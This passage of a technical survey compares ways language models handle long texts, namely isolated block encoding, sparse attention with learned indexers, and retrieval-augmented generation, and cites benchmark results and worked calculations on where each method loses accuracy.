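A model can interpret each block in a list of keys and values without the others, so the drop from 60.0 to 45.8 must have a different cause. Language models tend to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of their input, whatever these contain. Encoding 20 blocks separately creates 20 such beginnings, which draw attention away from the relevant text.

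Acharya and colleagues tested this with needle tasks at 64K tokens. Full attention scored 99.5%, and isolated blocks without an anchor scored 60.1%. Adding an anchor block with the real beginning of the text raised the score to 97.6%. Even an anchor of random tokens, which contains no information about the text, raised it to 90.6%. So most of the drop in this test came from the artificial beginnings, although an anchor of one repeated token reduced the score to zero.

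*APE* tries to repair the distortion without training. The model encodes a short shared opening once, so that there is only one beginning. Separately encoded blocks spread the attention weights too evenly, so *APE* lowers the softmax temperature, which means dividing the scores by a number below 1. Two scores that differ by 1 normally produce weights in a ratio of 2.7 to 1, and dividing them by 0.8 raises the ratio to 3.5 to 1. *APE* also applies a scaling factor to offset the increased total weight of the context relative to the rest of the prompt.

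With these changes, the models kept 98% of their normal performance on RAG tasks and 93% on tasks with worked examples. Plain isolation had lowered Llama 2 7B's performance by an average of 4.9% on RAG tasks and 49.0% on tasks with worked examples, and the model did especially badly on math problems that need several steps of reasoning. Comparing these two sets of figures overstates the improvement because they come from different models. In the main tests, the changes improved performance over plain isolation by 3.6% on RAG tasks and 7.9% on tasks with worked examples.

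### Training a model for isolated blocks

A more thorough remedy is to train the model with the blocks it will later use. Ma and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Their method, Block-Attention, also rotates the stored keys to match each passage's actual position in the prompt, so that the model has information about the order of the passages. The full-attention model in the table was trained on the same data.

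| Accuracy (%) | Full attention | Isolated blocks, no special training | Isolated blocks, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.5 | 48.3 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.2 | 42.9 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA | 74.8 | 42.1 | 72.3 |

Without special training, isolating the passages lowered scores by 9 to 13 points on the first two datasets, where one passage usually contains the answer. It lowered them by 30 to 33 points on the other two, whose questions connect facts from several passages. After about 800 training steps, the drops shrank to between 0.7 and 2.5 points, with the largest on HotpotQA. The trained model can evidently connect facts when it processes the question, even though no passage could attend to another.

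These passages are well suited to being split into blocks, however, because Wikipedia paragraphs usually name their subject. A passage about Thom Yorke makes sense on its own, unlike page 200 of a novel. With worked examples in separate blocks, the model scored 65.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 68.5% for full attention. It did no worse on grade-school math problems.

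Ma and colleagues trained the model with both blockwise and full attention. When they switched it back to full attention, it scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on all four datasets than the model trained only with full attention. A developer could therefore use one model for both separate documents, with isolated blocks, and a single continuous text, with full attention.

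## What is lost when attention reads only selected parts?

Sparse attention keeps the whole text in the cache, but each token attends to only a small part of it. This seems to reduce performance only slightly when the answer depends on a few tokens that stand out. Performance drops more when the text is full of similar entries or the evidence is spread over most of it. These losses are easy to miss because most published comparisons with full attention use tasks that need only a few passages.

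### How a token selects what to read

NVIDIA divides sparse attention into three stages. An indexer scores every earlier token or block using little compute, a selection step keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and ordinary attention runs only on those. If someone asks for the termination date in a contract of 100,000 tokens, the scores should be high around the words "terminates on". The layer keeps perhaps 2,048 tokens, including these, and computes the softmax over them alone. For the next token, it selects again from the full text, so nothing is permanently lost, as it can be in a recurrent model.

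Many designs select blocks of neighbouring tokens, partly because chips can fetch them from memory in bulk. Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) scores a block by comparing the query with the average of the block's keys. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), or NSA, has three branches: compressed versions of the blocks, the selected blocks in full, and a window of recent tokens. A learned gate combines their outputs. The window has its own branch because models learn local patterns faster, which could otherwise keep the other branches from learning much. *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies* (2025) reports an experiment with 340-million-parameter models that suggests the compressed branch mainly supplements the selected blocks.

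Selecting blocks by their average score can miss a block that contains one highly relevant token. Suppose the query's scores for the four tokens in one block are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and in another block 3, 3, 3 and 3. Full attention would put 97% of the weight on the first block, because e⁸ is far larger than 4e³. But the first block's average score is only 2, so a method that ranks blocks by their average would rank the second higher. Ranking blocks by their highest score solves this problem but can undervalue a block with several moderately relevant tokens. A block with the scores 4, 0, 0 and 0 would rank above the block of threes, although its exponentials add up to only 58, compared with 80 for the block of threes.

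According to 机器之心's *在数学上把稀疏注意力做对！腾讯Hy开源HiLS-Attention* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, NSA and two similar methods clearly lost accuracy at finding a single needle in texts of only 8K tokens. Tencent's HiLS-Attention corrects a block's score for how evenly the weight is spread within it. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend smaller blocks and a short convolution over the keys, which makes relevant blocks easier to tell from the others. With both changes, MoBA models that they trained from scratch matched full attention.

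### Selecting single tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) avoids blocks altogether. Its indexer is a small attention-like module with its own queries and keys, and it gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}^\top k_s\big)$$

Each indexer head j multiplies its query by the key, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The weights w depend on the current token and set how much each head counts. The indexer has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers, so comparing a query with a key takes much less computation than in the main attention. All the main attention heads in the layer then read the same 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

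*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek added this to an already trained model. For the first 2.1 billion tokens of extra training, the model kept full attention, and DeepSeek trained only the indexer, teaching it to imitate the attention weights summed over all heads. Each query then attended to only 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek trained all the parameters on another 944 billion tokens so the model could adapt.

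The model in *DeepSeek-V4* applies DSA to its merged cache entries in some layers and adds a small window of unmerged recent tokens. Its other attention layers merge the entries much more heavily and read all of them. These layers could help with holistic tasks because they give each token at least coarse information about the whole text.

| Design | What the search scores | When the model gets it |
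|---|---|---|
| MoBA | Blocks | From the start |
| NSA | Blocks | From the start |
| DSA in DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single tokens | After training with full attention |
| LongCat Sparse Attention | Blocks, then single tokens | When training reaches texts of 128K tokens |
| Latent Sparse Attention | Clusters of similar tokens | Either from the start or afterwards |

LongCat is a model from the Chinese company Meituan. In *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the attention budget of 2,048 tokens includes the first 16 tokens of the text and the 1,024 most recent. That leaves 1,008 tokens for everything in between, or about 0.1% of a 1M-token text.

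### The search becomes the main cost

If each query attends to only 2,048 selected tokens, the attention step needs about 2.1 billion comparisons per head for a text of 1M tokens, 256 times fewer than full attention. But to select those tokens, each head of DSA's indexer still makes all 550 billion comparisons, so once the text is long enough, the search takes longer than everything else.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) measured search time in GLM-5.3-Flash, whose indexer already scores only one merged key for every four tokens. At 10M tokens, the search took 98% of a sparse-attention layer's prefill time. If the search took no time, the layer's prefill would be 58 times as fast.

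One remedy is to search clusters of tokens with similar keys. The method divides the text into stretches of 512 tokens and sorts each stretch into clusters of about eight. For each query, it scores only the centre of each cluster and reads up to 4,096 tokens from the best clusters. It always includes the first four and the latest 512 tokens. At 10M tokens on GLM-5.3-Flash, one layer runs 22.7 times as fast in prefill and 4.6 times as fast in decoding as it does with the model's own sparse attention.

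The whole model speeds up less than its attention layers do, because the other layers take as long as before. With the text divided among eight chips, the wait for the first output token fell from about 450 seconds to 200 for a text of 10M tokens. For a text of 1M tokens, it fell by less than a tenth.

This version still compares every query with every cluster, so its computation grows quadratically with text length, though with a much smaller constant. A second version arranges the clusters in a tree and follows only the most promising branches, so its computation grows as n log n for n tokens. It lost accuracy on GLM-5.3-Flash beyond 1M tokens, scoring 55.8% on RULER at 10M, compared with 66.8% for the first version. Neither version shrinks the key-value cache, which takes 10 GiB per layer at 10M tokens.

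*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) describes another method from Meituan, which searches in two steps. It puts eight keys with similar directions into a group and eight groups on a page. Each page gets the score of its best group, so less relevant groups on the page don't lower its score. DSA's normal indexer then scores individual tokens, but only those on the best pages, at the start of the text and among the most recent tokens. At 1M tokens, selection is 4.7 times as fast as in DSA, and the whole model is 1.9 to 2 times as fast. Each query still scores every group, so this method also reduces the quadratic part of the computation without removing it.

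### Why a needle is easier than a count

A short calculation shows what a single query loses. Let p be the share of the full attention weight that falls on the selected tokens. Full attention returns a mixture of what the selected tokens contribute and what the rest contribute, and sparse attention returns only the first part. The difference is

$$o_{\text{selected}}-o_{\text{full}}=(1-p)\,(o_{\text{selected}}-o_{\text{rest}})$$

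If the selected text is a needle and its surroundings and holds 99% of the attention weight, the error is 1% of the difference between the selected and unselected text. If the weight is spread evenly over 131,072 tokens, a selection of 2,048 holds 1.6% of it, and the error is 98% of that difference. The error may still be small if the unselected text resembles the selected text, for example when the question is what language a document is in. But a count depends on every item, including those outside the selection.

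The model can use more than one query to answer a question. For example, a text of 128K tokens might contain 2,000 messages of about 65 tokens each, as in Oolong's synthetic part. A selection of 2,048 tokens covers only 31 whole messages. However, at the last token of each message, the model can attend to the whole message and record whether it is spam. To count the spam messages, it then needs only one token from each message, so 2,048 is barely enough. The indexer would still have to rank these 2,000 tokens above 129,000 others, and nothing guarantees that it has learned to. In a text of 1M tokens with 16,000 messages, the model would also need another stage, such as subtotals for every hundred messages.

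Choosing again in every layer helps as well. In a model with 60 layers, a token could in principle read 60 × 2,048 = 122,880 different tokens, nearly the whole text. In reality the selections seem to overlap a lot. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports what happens to DeepSeek-V3.2 when layers reuse each other's selections:

| Change in score (points) | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every second layer selects | −2.7 | +0.8 |
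| One layer in 8 selects | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| One layer in 16 selects | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| One layer in 32 selects | −8.6 | −29.8 |
| One in 32, after extra training | −6.4 | −5.2 |

The losses begin when 16 or more layers share a selection, so the model needs several fresh selections, but far fewer than one per layer. The RULER score also drops in the first row, but this looks like chance because sharing among more layers did less harm. Scores on LongBench v2 fall most, perhaps because its questions require several passages and the model may be unable to select the next passage until it has read the previous one. Extra training recovered most of that loss, so a model can partly learn to work with fewer selections.

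### How far attention can be thinned

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence broken down by type of task. It applies six sparse attention methods to already trained models from three families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, without further training to adapt the models. Its nine tasks cover different combinations of scope and dispersion, the two scales proposed by Goldman and colleagues.

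| Type of task | Example | Share of attention at which accuracy suffers |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one place | Answer a question about one document among several | Little loss even at 1/20 |
| Several questions at once | Answer 16 questions about different chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Scattered or extensive evidence | Follow a chain of variables, or list the chapters in which nobody buys anything | Loss at 1/2 to 1/3 with some methods |

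The middle row is still retrieval, since each answer is in one place, but the model has to look in more than one place to find all sixteen. The number of separate facts a task requires therefore matters, as well as whether the task is holistic. Multi-hop tasks, where the model needs one fact to find the next, were about as sensitive as aggregation tasks, although they require far less text.

The results also support the argument for repeating the selection as the queries change. During prefill, one method used a set of tokens shared by all queries, plus tokens at fixed distances, and did well on retrieval. Another selected blocks of text separately for each block of queries, and did better on chains of variables and on the chapters without purchases. During decoding, the Quest method keeps the full cache and selects from it again for every new token. It generally tolerated more thinning than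 methods that permanently delete entries, though it did worse at finding several needles in random symbols.

With one twentieth of the attention, the average relative loss of performance was about 33% at 16K tokens, 26% at 32K and 20% at 64K. To keep the loss near 20%, the models needed about 1,600 tokens per query at 16K, 2,200 at 32K and 3,300 at 64K, which is a smaller share of the longer texts but more tokens in total. A fixed budget of 2,048 tokens should therefore reduce performance more as texts get longer.

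These figures probably overstate the loss for models like DeepSeek-V3.2, which were trained with their indexer. Some of the loss comes from poor selection, and Kubicek and colleagues tested how much would remain if selection were perfect. They let each query of Qwen3.8-27B read the tokens with the highest true attention weights, along with the beginning of the text and the latest 512 tokens. At 128K tokens, selecting 512 tokens kept 98% of the model's RULER accuracy, and selecting 16 was enough to find a single needle. As fewer tokens were selected, accuracy fell first on a word-counting task and on the two hardest needle tasks, where the text is full of similar needles.

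So sparse attention has trouble with some retrieval tasks but not others. Finding one of 1,000 similar entries can be as hard for it as counting, presumably because the model spreads its attention weights over all the candidates until it has identified the right one.

### Comparisons with full attention

DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with its full-attention predecessor, using the same post-training for both. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over several documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, a set of questions about long stories. *DeepSeek-V3.2* concludes that there was no substantial loss on short or long texts. However, the sparse model had trained on 944 billion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

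In 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan compared methods task by task, including on summarization. The table shows five of their ten tasks and the overall average. Both sparse methods select 2,048 tokens.

| Score | Qwen3-4B, full | DSA | LongCat Recall | Hunyuan-7B, full | DSA | LongCat Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (linking documents) | 25.4 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
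| HotpotQA (linking documents) | 59.0 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| 2WikiMQA (linking documents) | 43.5 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| QMSum (meeting summaries) | 22.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| Average of all ten | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |

MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, was the only benchmark where scores fell for both models. Summary scores did not fall, but this is weak evidence about tasks that require understanding the whole text. QMSum summaries cover what a meeting decided on a given topic, so parts of the transcript may be irrelevant, and the usual method gives higher scores for similar wording. Selecting 2,048 tokens also keeps a large share of a short text, about a fifth of one with 10K tokens.

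For a harder test, Kubicek and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same data, which rules out differences in training. The models have about 0.5 billion parameters and use attention in a quarter of their layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Each sparse model attends to about 2,560 tokens per query.

| Attention | Loss at 128K (nats) | RULER at 4K (%) | RULER at 32K (%) | RULER at 128K (%) |
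|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.085 | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 1.085 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |
| NSA | 1.117 | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| PISA (blocks in a tree) | 1.100 | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Recent tokens only | 1.154 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

All four sparse models read about the same amount, so how a model selects text clearly matters more than how much it reads. The problem is barely visible in the loss. PISA's loss is only 0.015 nats above that of full attention, yet its RULER score at 128K is less than half as high. NSA was already 14 points behind at 4K, where the 2,560 tokens it reads make up more than half of the text, so something other than skipping text must also have lowered its score.

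Selection can even help at extreme lengths. Suppose a needle's score is 12 higher than every other token's. Its weight is then e¹², or about 163,000, times that of any other token. Among 128K tokens, the needle gets 55% of the total weight, but among 10M it gets only 1.5%, because millions of tiny weights add up. If the layer first selects 4,096 tokens, including the needle, the needle gets 98%. Tencent's researchers suggest a related explanation for HiLS-Attention's results on variable tracking, which 机器之心 reports were up to 50% better than those of full attention.

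This may be why Qwen3.8-27B scored higher on RULER at 10M tokens with Latent Sparse Attention (63.9%) than with full attention (59.9%). However, full attention was tested under unusual conditions, because the researchers had stretched the model's position codes by a factor of 40. At up to 1M tokens, the sparse version stayed within five points of full attention.

Kubicek and colleagues also built PaperTrail, which hides invented findings in collections of real scientific papers. Some questions require a fact from one paper, while others require connecting facts from two papers or from three or more. At 10M tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash scored above 90% on single facts with either kind of sparse attention. On questions connecting two papers, it scored 76.7% with its own sparse attention and 56.7% with the faster search. On questions connecting three or more, no version of either model scored above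 19%. A faster search can thus preserve performance on simple lookup but considerably reduce it on questions that combine facts.

### What SubQ's scores show

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) makes the most ambitious claims for sparse attention. The company replaced full attention in an existing open-weight model, then trained it on about a trillion more tokens of long text. The model found single needles 98% of the time at 12M tokens while computing attention for only 0.13% of the token pairs. This fits the experiments above, in which single-needle retrieval was the last ability to decline.

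Subquadratic reports that SubQ Savant, released in December 2026, uses compute for both selection and attention that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. That would remove the quadratic search, and the waiting times reported earlier are consistent with this claim. The company also reports 92.6% on RULER at 4M tokens, 68% on LongBench v2 and 84.5% on AA-LCR. It lists competitors' scores only for AA-LCR, where GPT-6 Luna scores 84.2%.

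Savant's RULER score of 92.6% depends on counting as well as retrieval. Even if Savant solved the other eleven tasks perfectly, it would need to average 52% on the two word-counting tasks to reach that score. In Kubicek and colleagues' tests at 10M tokens, every method scored 5% or less on one counting task and the two hardest needle tasks, which limits the average across all thirteen tasks to about 78%. Savant must do much better on at least some of those three tasks, although it was also tested at an easier length, 4M tokens.

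The LongBench v2 score covers texts from 8K to 2M tokens, so it doesn't show how well Savant reasons at 4M tokens. Qwen3.8-27B with full attention and GLM-5.3-Flash with sparse attention both scored 70% on a sample of 60 LongBench v2 questions, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Savant's 68% therefore looks normal for a current model on tasks that require finding a few passages and reasoning about them. Neither benchmark tests whether Savant can add up thousands of events described in ordinary prose, where reading only a small selection of the text should reduce accuracy most.

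## When can retrieval replace reading the whole text?

RAG can replace reading the whole text when the answer lies in one or a few passages that resemble the question. In *Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) compare RAG to sparse attention in which a separate search system picks what the model reads. Ordinary RAG selects only once, before the model has read anything, whereas sparse attention selects again for every token, so a bad selection is harder to correct in RAG. Many newer methods let the model search again after it has read the first results.

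### From a text to a handful of passages

A basic RAG system works in five steps:

1. A program cuts the text into chunks, often of about 300 words.
2. An embedding model, usually a small transformer, turns each chunk into a vector. Its training gives similar vectors to questions and the passages that answer them.
3. The same model, or a second one trained with it, turns the question into a vector.
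4. The program multiplies the question's vector with each chunk's vector entry by entry and adds up the products, as attention does with queries and keys. It keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, typically 5 to 20.
5. The language model reads these chunks together with the question and writes the answer.

A text of 1M tokens can be split into 2,048 chunks of 512 tokens. Embedding them takes about 540 million comparisons per attention head, roughly a thousandth of what full attention takes, and the embedding model is also much smaller than the language model. If each chunk's vector has 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes, the whole index takes up 4 MiB. The key-value cache for the same text takes up 128 GiB in the 32-layer model from the worked example.

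Each question then requires about 2 million multiplications for the search, and the model has to read only a few thousand tokens. A model that reads the full text can also save work on later questions by keeping its cache, but the cache takes up 128 GiB of storage, and the chip has to read it again for every token it generates. RAG therefore uses fewer resources, whether there is one question or a thousand.

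Retrieval is also cheaper than reading the whole text. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on LongBench v2 questions about texts that averaged 188,000 tokens. A question cost 43 cents with the full text and 2.4 cents with RAG.

### The chance of finding every passage

The model can use only what the search returns. Suppose the search finds each relevant passage with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The probability of finding all of them falls quickly as their number grows:

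| Passages needed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding all | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |

To find all twenty passages 95% of the time, the search would need a 99.7% chance of finding each one. If each passage is in a different chunk, it would also have to return at least twenty chunks, so a system that returns ten would fail however good its scores are.

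Real searches don't fit this calculation exactly. Several facts may be in the same chunk, which helps. But if the question is about the nationality of a song's singer, the passage that gives the nationality may not mention the song. The search is then much less likely to find that passage than the one that names the singer, so the calculation is too optimistic.

### Why comparisons with long-context models disagree

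Xu and colleagues compared RAG with longer context windows on seven datasets, most of which consist of questions about documents. The average text length in each dataset ranged from 4,900 to 84,800 tokens. With RAG, the model read five chunks, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, while without RAG it read as much of the text as fit into its window.

| Average score, Llama 2 70B | As much text as fits | Five retrieved chunks |
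|---|---|---|
| 4K window | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| 16K window | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 32K window | 37.4 | 39.6 |

RAG helped even when the model could have read far more text. On MuSiQue, whose questions link facts from several documents, it raised the 32K version's score from 19.1 to 26.7. But on QuALITY, whose texts average 6,600 tokens and usually fit completely, it lowered the score from 73.8 to 69.6. Returning 20 chunks instead of five didn't help on average. Xu and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text distracted the model, or that it had trouble using information from the middle of its input, a weakness known as "lost in the middle".

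A year later, Google DeepMind's *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) reported the opposite result for newer models. RAG again returned five 300-word chunks. The table shows the average over nine datasets and the individual results for five of them.

| Score | Gemini 1.5 Pro, full text | RAG | GPT-4o, full text | RAG | GPT-3.5 Turbo, full text | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
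| MultiFieldQA (single documents) | 52.3 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| QMSum (meeting summaries on a topic) | 20.7 | 19.5 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
| MuSiQue (linking documents) | 40.2 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 16.4 |
| Novels, open questions | 43.1 | 19.5 | 32.4 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Novels, multiple choice | 85.6 | 51.1 | 76.4 | 41.1 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Average | 49.7 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 30.3 |

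Much of the reversal comes from differences between the models. Xu and colleagues extended their models' 4K-token windows with a little extra training, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were much better at using long texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo still did better with RAG on the novels, most of which were too long for its 16K-token window. Part of the gap also comes from giving the model only five chunks. In the Google study, RAG with more than 50 chunks performed about as well as the full text.

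The study lists four typical causes of RAG's failures: the question needs several steps, is too general to search for, is too long and complicated for the embedding model, or is implicit. An example of an implicit question is what caused the shadow behind a spaceship, when the passage describing the cause never mentions the shadow. In stories, most failures came from implicit questions.

RAG and the full text gave identical answers to 63% of the questions, including some wrong ones. This overlap is the basis for Self-Route, a method in which the model tries RAG first and reads the full text only if it judges the question unanswerable from the retrieved chunks. GPT-4o scored 48.9 this way, about the same as with full texts, and used 61% as many tokens. Gemini scored three points lower than with full texts and used 38% as many tokens.

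### Results by type of question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, attribute some of the disagreement to poor tests. If a text has 5,000 tokens, 20 chunks can contain nearly all of it, so the model reads almost the same text with RAG as with full context. In other tests, the texts were too long for the models, so the evaluators deleted the middle, which may have contained the answer. When Li and colleagues instead gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each part of a novel separately and combined its answers by vote, its multiple-choice score rose from 67.7% to 87.9%. GPT-4o had scored 76.0% with the middle missing.

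Their own benchmark has 2,326 questions about novels, financial reports and groups of related papers, all short enough to fit in the models' 32K- or 128K-token windows. The table shows the full-text score, then the RAG score, for texts of about 32K tokens.

| Accuracy (%), full text / RAG | Finding one passage | Reasoning | Comparing two parts | Recognising unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
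| GPT-4o | 86.3 / 82.6 | 75.5 / 68.5 | 79.7 / 46.6 | 72.3 / 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 66.8 | 66.3 / 51.4 | 86.1 / 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.3 / 81.6 | 74.1 / 65.2 | 68.9 / 49.2 | 85.1 / 83.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 54.5 / 72.4 | 29.8 / 45.7 | 29.0 / 43.6 | 35.3 / 71.7 |

For the three stronger models, RAG nearly matches the full text when one passage is enough, but falls far behind when the model has to compare two parts. A comparison may need only two passages, so the amount of text isn't the problem. GPT-4o with RAG got 82.6% of single-passage questions right. If the two passages in a comparison were independent and each as easy as the single one, it should get about 68% (0.826²) right, but it got 47%. One likely reason is that a comparison question is represented by a single vector covering two topics, which may match neither passage well.

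RAG does better on unanswerable questions partly because the model tends to reply that the text doesn't mention the matter when the search returns nothing relevant. That reply is right for these questions, but wrong if the search has missed the relevant passage.

Mistral-Nemo did better with RAG on everything, and RAG's overall advantage grew to 38 points at 128K tokens. This fits *Marathon*, where RAG helped most of the small models. Across the eleven models in *LaRA*, scores were 2.4 points higher with the full text at 32K tokens, but 3.7 points higher with RAG at 128K. So RAG can help when a model handles long texts badly, and whether it handles them badly depends on their length.

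More recent studies mostly favour the full text when it fits in the context window. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 whole novels, after removing questions that any of four leading models could answer from memory. When the novel fit, the full text beat a single search by an average of 10.9 points and agentic RAG, in which the model can search up to eight times, by 4.4. However, the single search returned only three chunks of 512 tokens, less than 1% of a typical novel in the test, so some of the benefit of searching repeatedly may come from reading more. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), controlled comparisons have found that a well-tuned single search can match more elaborate systems when both pass the same number of tokens to the model.

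Even when the full text gives better results on average, it may help with only a minority of questions. In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models on *LaRA* and found that the full text gave a better answer than RAG for 18% of the questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and for 31% to 36% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their method chooses between the two before any search, based on the question, the document's type and length, and its first lines. With a small model trained for this, the choice costs $0.00016, while reading 100,000 tokens with the large model Qwen3-235B costs $0.028. But the choice is hard to get right, and without special training Qwen3-235B chose the better option about 70% of the time on a single try.

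### Training the search to take several steps

*Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025) trains the search and leaves the language model unchanged. One embedding model encodes the chunks. Another encodes the question together with the chunks found so far, producing a new search vector after each pick. In the example of the singer's nationality, the first search can find the singer's name, so the second can look for a passage about that person.

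The score of a chunk a, given the question and the earlier picks s, is again the product of two vectors. During training, the system picks chunks at random, and those with higher scores are more probable:

$$Q(s,a)=E_s(s)^\top E_a(a),\qquad P(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

α is larger at the start of training, so the system tries many different chunks, and then falls to zero, so the system always picks the chunk with the highest score. At the end of each search, the system receives a reward of 1 if its picks include every passage the answer depends on, and 0 otherwise. The score Q is a prediction of this reward. If the best next chunk after the first pick has a score of 0.9, training moves the first pick's score towards 0.9. The system therefore learns to give a high score to a passage that doesn't contain the answer but makes it possible to find the next passage.

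Order matters in stories, so each chunk's vector also includes its position relative to the chunks already found. Chunks before the first found chunk get positions from 0 to 9, those between the first and second found chunks get positions from 10 to 19, and so on. If the system has found chunks 200 and 600, chunk 400 gets position 14.5. In a text ten times as long, the chunk halfway between the two found chunks gets the same number, which may be why a search trained on 4K tokens still works at 1M.

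Training took no more than 12 hours on one A100 chip, but it required data with the relevant passages marked. On a BABILong task that requires at least three facts in the right order, the search trained with the reward scored 96.8% for finding the right passages in texts of 128K tokens. An untrained version with the same steps scored 15.3%, and a version given supervised training on the marked passages scored 18.3%.

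*Q-RAG* also compares RAG with recurrent designs on the same tasks, which few papers do. The LongRoPE2 method extends a transformer's position codes to longer texts.

| RULER score (%) | Text length | Eight needle tasks | Questions, one fact | Questions, linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 4K | 96.5 | 56.5 | 48.8 |
| | 32K | 88.0 | 41.8 | 38.5 |
| LongRoPE2, 8B | 4K | 99.7 | 79 | 60 |
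| | 32K | 98.9 | 72 | 55 |
| | 128K | 96.7 | 56 | 50 |
| Q-RAG | 4K | 100 | 62 | 67 |
| | 32K | 100 | 59 | 65 |
| | 128K | 100 | 55 | 65 |
| | 1M | 99.7 | 52 | 61 |

Titans and Atlas, two recurrent designs whose memory keeps learning as they read, have scores only on single-needle tasks of up to 16K tokens. At 16K tokens, Titans scored 96.2% and 80.2% on two of these tasks, Atlas scored 97% and 84%, and Q-RAG scored 100% on both.

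Q-RAG was the only system with a score at 1M tokens, so these results don't show that RAG beats recurrence at that length. Most of the other scores come from the models' own papers, the models differ in size and training, and the Mamba-2 model includes attention layers. The full-attention model did better on single-fact questions up to 128K tokens, although its lead shrank from 17 points to one. Q-RAG's clearest advantage is on questions about linked facts, where a single search usually performs worst.

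The table also leaves out variable tracking and the two word-counting tasks, which are three of RULER's 13 tasks. In these tests, Q-RAG passes at most four 64-token chunks to the language model, and no model could count the words in a 128K-token text from those 256 tokens.

On BABILong, Q-RAG had the highest average score from 1M to 10M tokens, ahead of the Recurrent Memory Transformer and a later recurrent design that had also been trained on the benchmark. The Recurrent Memory Transformer's earlier lead over GPT-4 with ordinary RAG therefore seems to come more from training on the task than from recurrence.

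But finding the relevant passages doesn't guarantee a right answer. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, a version of Q-RAG found all the relevant passages 83% of the time when it picked two passages and 98% when it picked five. The share of Qwen3-14B's answers that exactly matched the reference rose only from 56% to 58%.

### Summaries in advance and notes along the way

A better search doesn't help much if nearly every passage is relevant. A language model can instead process the whole text in advance and store summaries for the search to find. RAPTOR (2024) groups chunks with similar vectors and has the model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries until only a few are left. The search covers every level, so a broad question can match a summary and a narrow one can match an original chunk. If each summary is a quarter as long as its input, the model reads about 1.33 times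 the length of the text (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) and writes summaries totalling about a third of the text's length.

In GraphRAG, the model extracts people, places and other things from every chunk, along with the relations between them. A program divides the resulting network into closely connected groups. In a well-known version from Microsoft, the model writes a summary of each group. To answer a question about the whole text, it drafts a partial answer from each summary and merges the drafts. The approach was first used on data that already formed a network, such as databases of linked facts. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes its later extension to ordinary text.

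Both methods take much more computation to set up than an ordinary index, because a full language model has to read the whole text. For this reason, Sorokin and colleagues consider graph methods extremely slow when every question comes with a new text. If thousands of questions concern the same archive, the setup computation per question becomes small.

These summaries have the same weakness as a recurrent model's state, because the model writes them before it knows the question. A summary might mention that many of 2,000 text messages were advertisements without giving a number. The system can still search the original chunks, but it would again have to find hundreds of passages.

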